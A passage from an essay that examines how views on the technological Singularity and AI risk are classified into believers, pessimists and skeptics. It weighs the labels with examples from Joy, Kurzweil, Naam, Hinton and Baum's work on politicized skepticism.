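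Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Amodei's proposal falls short. He puts the chance of extinction at about one in two. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much of their problem is coordination, since any of them could stop alone. Irving and Amodei both want slower development, but they disagree about whether a company that believes in the danger should wait for its rivals before slowing down.

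## What do such classifications add to the debate, and what do they distort?

Many survey respondents and signatories of open letters fit two of the four stances, or none. A classification can still help readers see which argument a person is making, but it can also lead them to expect the wrong one.

### Separating fact from value

*Singing the Singularity* (Treder, 2009) quotes the organizers of the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, as writing that some people regard the Singularity as positive and work to hasten it, while others view it as "dangerous, undesirable, or unlikely". That puts Joy and Horgan in the same group, although different evidence would change their minds. A reliable defense against engineered plagues would reassure Joy but not sway Horgan, who doubts the forecast itself. The four-stance classification separates the two men because it sorts people first by whether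 they think the Singularity will happen, and then by whether they think it would be good.

The question of fact can contain more than one question. *what will more intelligence actually*, a 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, declares that artificial general intelligence "is certainly here", which many skeptics deny, but finds little of the transformation that believers expected to follow. The scheme would probably group this view with the view that machines cannot reason at all, although more evidence of what machines can do would challenge only the second.

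Putting optimists and pessimists on the same branch also corrects the mistake of treating them as opposites. Rozek (2006), in *As I See It*, called Kurzweil and Joy "the Yin and Yang of technological consequence prediction". *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes Joy's article as an "apostasy", which is more accurate, but Joy gave up only Kurzweil's hope. He kept Kurzweil's forecast, so proof that robotics and nanotechnology were stalling would undermine both men's predictions.

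Public officials can also overlook the premise that optimists and pessimists share, which is that advanced AI will transform society. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a warning that AI might cause human extinction, signed by many leading researchers. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the developers' alarm when he proposed steps toward governing AI globally. Fisher and Severini object that he treated the warning as the uniform view of experts, who in fact disagreed about whether advanced AI would be good and about whether it would transform society at all. The second disagreement is easy to miss in an argument between optimists and pessimists, and a classification that includes skeptics makes it visible. Guterres may still have been right to act, since people can take precautions against a danger without first deciding that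 it is likely.

### A text for each position

A scheme that names an advocate for each position also gives newcomers something to read on each one. Reynolds (2010), in *The futures that don't need us, that didn't happen*, noticed that Joy's article was the only cautious piece on the reading list for that year's Singularity Summit. Anyone using the four stances as a checklist would have looked for a skeptic as well. But the scheme's choice of Murphy as the skeptic doesn't help them, because the piece he was chosen for remains unidentified.

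Single texts also leave out the replies, so a newcomer who reads only Joy will not see Kurzweil's objections. The 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses* followed most of its essays with a short critical response. In a 2013 review, the sociologist Ted Goertzel thought this arrangement made the book much more than the sum of its parts. An essay and its reply show where two people disagree, which a newcomer can't easily work out from four separate manifestos.

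### When a stance sounds like a mood

"Optimist" and "pessimist" are everyday words for temperament, so they can lead readers to explain a belief by the believer's character. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who quit Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI, has encouraged this himself. Fisher and Severini report that he thinks techno-utopians and techno-pessimists differ in disposition and mood, not on technical matters, and that he attributes his own concern to being "mildly depressed".

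Fisher and Severini instead attribute disagreement about AI's future to different assumptions about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether innovation speeds up in the long run. People can argue about each of these, and be wrong, whatever their temperament. But the paper does not directly refute Hinton, because it deals with whether AI will transform society and sets aside his subject, whether the result would be good.

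Changes of mind are better evidence against his explanation. Joy and Yudkowsky each became a pessimist after changing his mind about a technical question, though presumably neither man's temperament changed much. A lasting disposition can affect how much evidence a person needs to change sides, but it can't explain why they did so in a particular year.

Temperament can legitimately influence judgments of value. Two people may agree that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe but disagree about whether great benefits would justify that risk. Neither has made a mistake about technology. Hinton's explanation may fit this disagreement well, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether 10 percent is the right figure.

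Words like "optimist" and "pessimist" also change meaning depending on who uses them. *Foom & Doom 1* uses "optimists" for people who put the probability of doom at about 50 percent or less. By that standard, someone who agreed with the 30 percent estimate of extinction risk that alarmed Joy would be an optimist.

### One advocate for each stance

Goertzel complained that many of the skeptics in *Singularity Hypotheses* "demolish straw men". He said they labored to show that nobody can prove the Singularity will happen, which none of the authors had claimed, and mostly attacked Kurzweil's popular work instead of the more careful essays in the book. His complaint also fits some well-known skeptics elsewhere. Horgan, for example, wrote in Scientific American that his skepticism came from comparing Kurzweil's claims with what was happening in science. That comparison can discredit Kurzweil's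 dates, but it does not address Good's argument. Goertzel's complaint does not fit Thorstad, who concentrates on Good, Bostrom and Chalmers.

Critics who focus on Kurzweil have a reasonable defense. A commenter under Treder's essay guessed that about 10,000 times as many people had become fans of the Singularity through Kurzweil's work as through the online discussions of Yudkowsky's institute, and compared the institute's supporters to Rosicrucians complaining that Richard Dawkins had overlooked them when he attacked Christianity. The number is rhetorical, but critics who want to correct public opinion should answer the version of the Singularity that the public knows. Those who want to find out whether it will happen need the strongest version, which the most famous advocate may not have written.

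A classification can also rely on a text that no longer reflects its author's views. Another commenter objected that Treder had defined singularitarians by a declaration that Yudkowsky had written roughly ten years earlier and no longer agreed with.

The people an advocate supposedly represents may not want to be associated with that advocate. On LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, an editor of an article about the Singularity undid someone's addition with the explanation "Bill Joy not considered especially insightful in these parts". Many of today's best-known pessimists about AI have written for that forum. A newcomer who took Joy's article as the standard statement of their view would learn about gray goo and engineered plagues, but little about why a trained machine might acquire the wrong aims.

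### Ramez Naam and the word "skeptic"

In 2014 Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* called Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, "one of the most vocal critics of the Singularity". George Dvorsky, a futurist who expected machine superintelligence, reported the description as "Singularity skeptic" and challenged Naam to a debate, which they published as *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*

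Dvorsky supposed that Naam did not believe in superhuman AI and was therefore denying what many theorists considered an existential risk. Naam replied that he was completely sure people could, in principle, build machines more intelligent than themselves. He thought this was much harder and further away than enthusiasts believed, and he objected to the word "Singularity" because no graph would suddenly go to infinity. He also took the danger of runaway algorithms seriously, but ended by calling himself "wildly optimistic" about the future.

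Naam is a skeptic under the four-stance classification because he doubts that acceleration will be dramatic. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he supposes for illustration that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40 percent more intelligent than itself. That successor could design one only 19 percent more intelligent again, and the series would level off at twice the first machine's intelligence.

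This ceiling depends on each machine having the same amount of time and starting from scratch. Suppose instead that machines keep their predecessors' results and go on working. If reaching intelligence N takes a total effort of N², and a machine supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence, then d(N²)/dt = kN, which simplifies to dN/dt = k/2. Intelligence would rise by the same amount every year without limit. That still supports Naam's case against an explosion, but under his own assumption about difficulty, machines could eventually become far more intelligent than people.

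The label fitted Naam, but Dvorsky wrongly took Naam's doubt about the speed of change to mean doubt about superhuman machines and their dangers. After comparing their views, both men wanted to replace "Singularity" with more specific terms.

In *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, Hertling (2014) disagreed with Naam without relying on labels. He compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying several poorly known quantities. Two people who break down their estimates this way can find which quantity they disagree on, even if one would ordinarily call the other a skeptic.

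### Can skepticism serve an interest?

A label can also affect whom people trust. Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, describes politicized skepticism as doubt expressed in public for some purpose other than improving understanding. His model is the "tobacco strategy" from the 1950s debates over smoking and cancer. Its users claim that the science of a risk is unsettled so that governments will not regulate a profitable product. Industry interests and opponents of regulation later applied it to climate change.

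Baum argues that AI companies could cast doubt on the risks of their products as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did, perhaps more effectively. The people who know most about the technology would be building it, whereas most of the scientists who assessed the risks of tobacco and fossil fuels worked outside those industries. Nobody can test a machine that does not exist, so the doubt could last a long time. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks through which people get their information.

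But he found little evidence that this was already happening. In 2018 skeptics were not running advertising campaigns, and much of the discussion was constructive and took place in scholarly journals. He saw hints of political motives among academics who feared that further exaggerated promises would lead to cuts in AI funding, as had happened in the 1970s. He also suspected such motives in the psychologist Steven Pinker and in executives such as Mark Zuckerberg, but admitted that he knew of no documents about Pinker's motives and that one observer's explanation of Zuckerberg's might be conjecture. He cited a survey of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence that found only two dismissive of its risks.

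The comparison with tobacco has a deeper weakness. Scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer while the industry was disputing it. They have no comparable evidence about superintelligence, and Baum thought they were less likely to reach a consensus on it than on climate change. His paper is a good reason to ask who pays for a skeptic's work, but it isn't evidence that any particular skeptic is insincere or wrong.

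Baum also recognized that a company might express concern about superintelligence in order to look responsible and avoid regulation. This possibility matters more now that the heads of leading AI companies warn about their own products. Noema's December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a similar accusation against believers, arguing that their stories do "very intentional political work" and that governments are concentrating on speculative future systems, but it concedes that the European Union's AI Act also tries to regulate present harms. Anyone can make this kind of accusation, and it would apply to Baum too, since he directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which depends on people taking catastrophes seriously.

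The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang traced fears of AI to Silicon Valley. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander replied that the theory behind them came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before technology billionaires did. This is a good answer to Chiang's account of where the fear came from, but the theory's origin doesn't show whether it is correct.

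### Who sets the default?

Calling doubters "skeptics" can imply that acceleration is the normal expectation and that they must argue against it. Some believers use harsher terms, such as Dvorsky's "Singularity-denialism" and "AGI Denialism", which the futurist David Wood used in his review of *Singularity Hypotheses*. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) says the idea that superintelligence will arrive soon after machines take over AI research is now "almost the default story of AI progress". In 2000, Kurzweil had to persuade people that such a thing was possible.

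Whoever drew up the four stances might have gained from making acceleration the default. If it was Smart, he had a website and a nonprofit to promote. But skeptics have used similar labels. Logan and Braga (2020), in *AI and the Singularity*, introduced a collection of writers whose positions ranged "from advocates to skeptics". They had asked the contributors to support or criticize their lead paper, in which they argued that the Singularity rests on a false premise. Fisher and Severini also call the doubters "skeptics", but place the heavier burden of argument on believers.

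The label "skeptic" can spare people from having to defend their own forecasts. Modis criticizes Kurzweil's predictions but also makes his own. Fisher and Severini recall that in 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the growth of the internet and expected use to level off at around 72 percent, though he called the figure notional. About 92 percent of Americans now use the internet. Readers who think of Modis only as a skeptic may not check how accurate his own forecasts have been.

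A defender of the scheme can reply that any hypothesis divides people this way. When the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents drift, some geologists accepted the idea, many rejected it and others waited for more evidence. Calling his opponents skeptics would not have made drift the accepted view, since they remained the majority for decades. This is a good answer to the complaint about the word "skeptic", but someone still has to choose which hypothesis to discuss. If the hypothesis were that technology will keep improving at its present rate, Kurzweil and Joy would both be skeptics, along with everyone who expects stagnation.

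Fisher and Severini offer an alternative that treats no outcome as the default. They describe three possible worlds, which differ in how fast innovations appear relative to the bottlenecks that hold technology back. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, progresses steadily if the two keep pace, and reaches a singularity if innovations grow faster. Anyone who expects one of these worlds has a forecast to defend, including the two kinds of people whom the four stances group together as skeptics. But nobody has a common unit for measuring bottlenecks and innovations, so it would be hard to tell which forecast was coming true.
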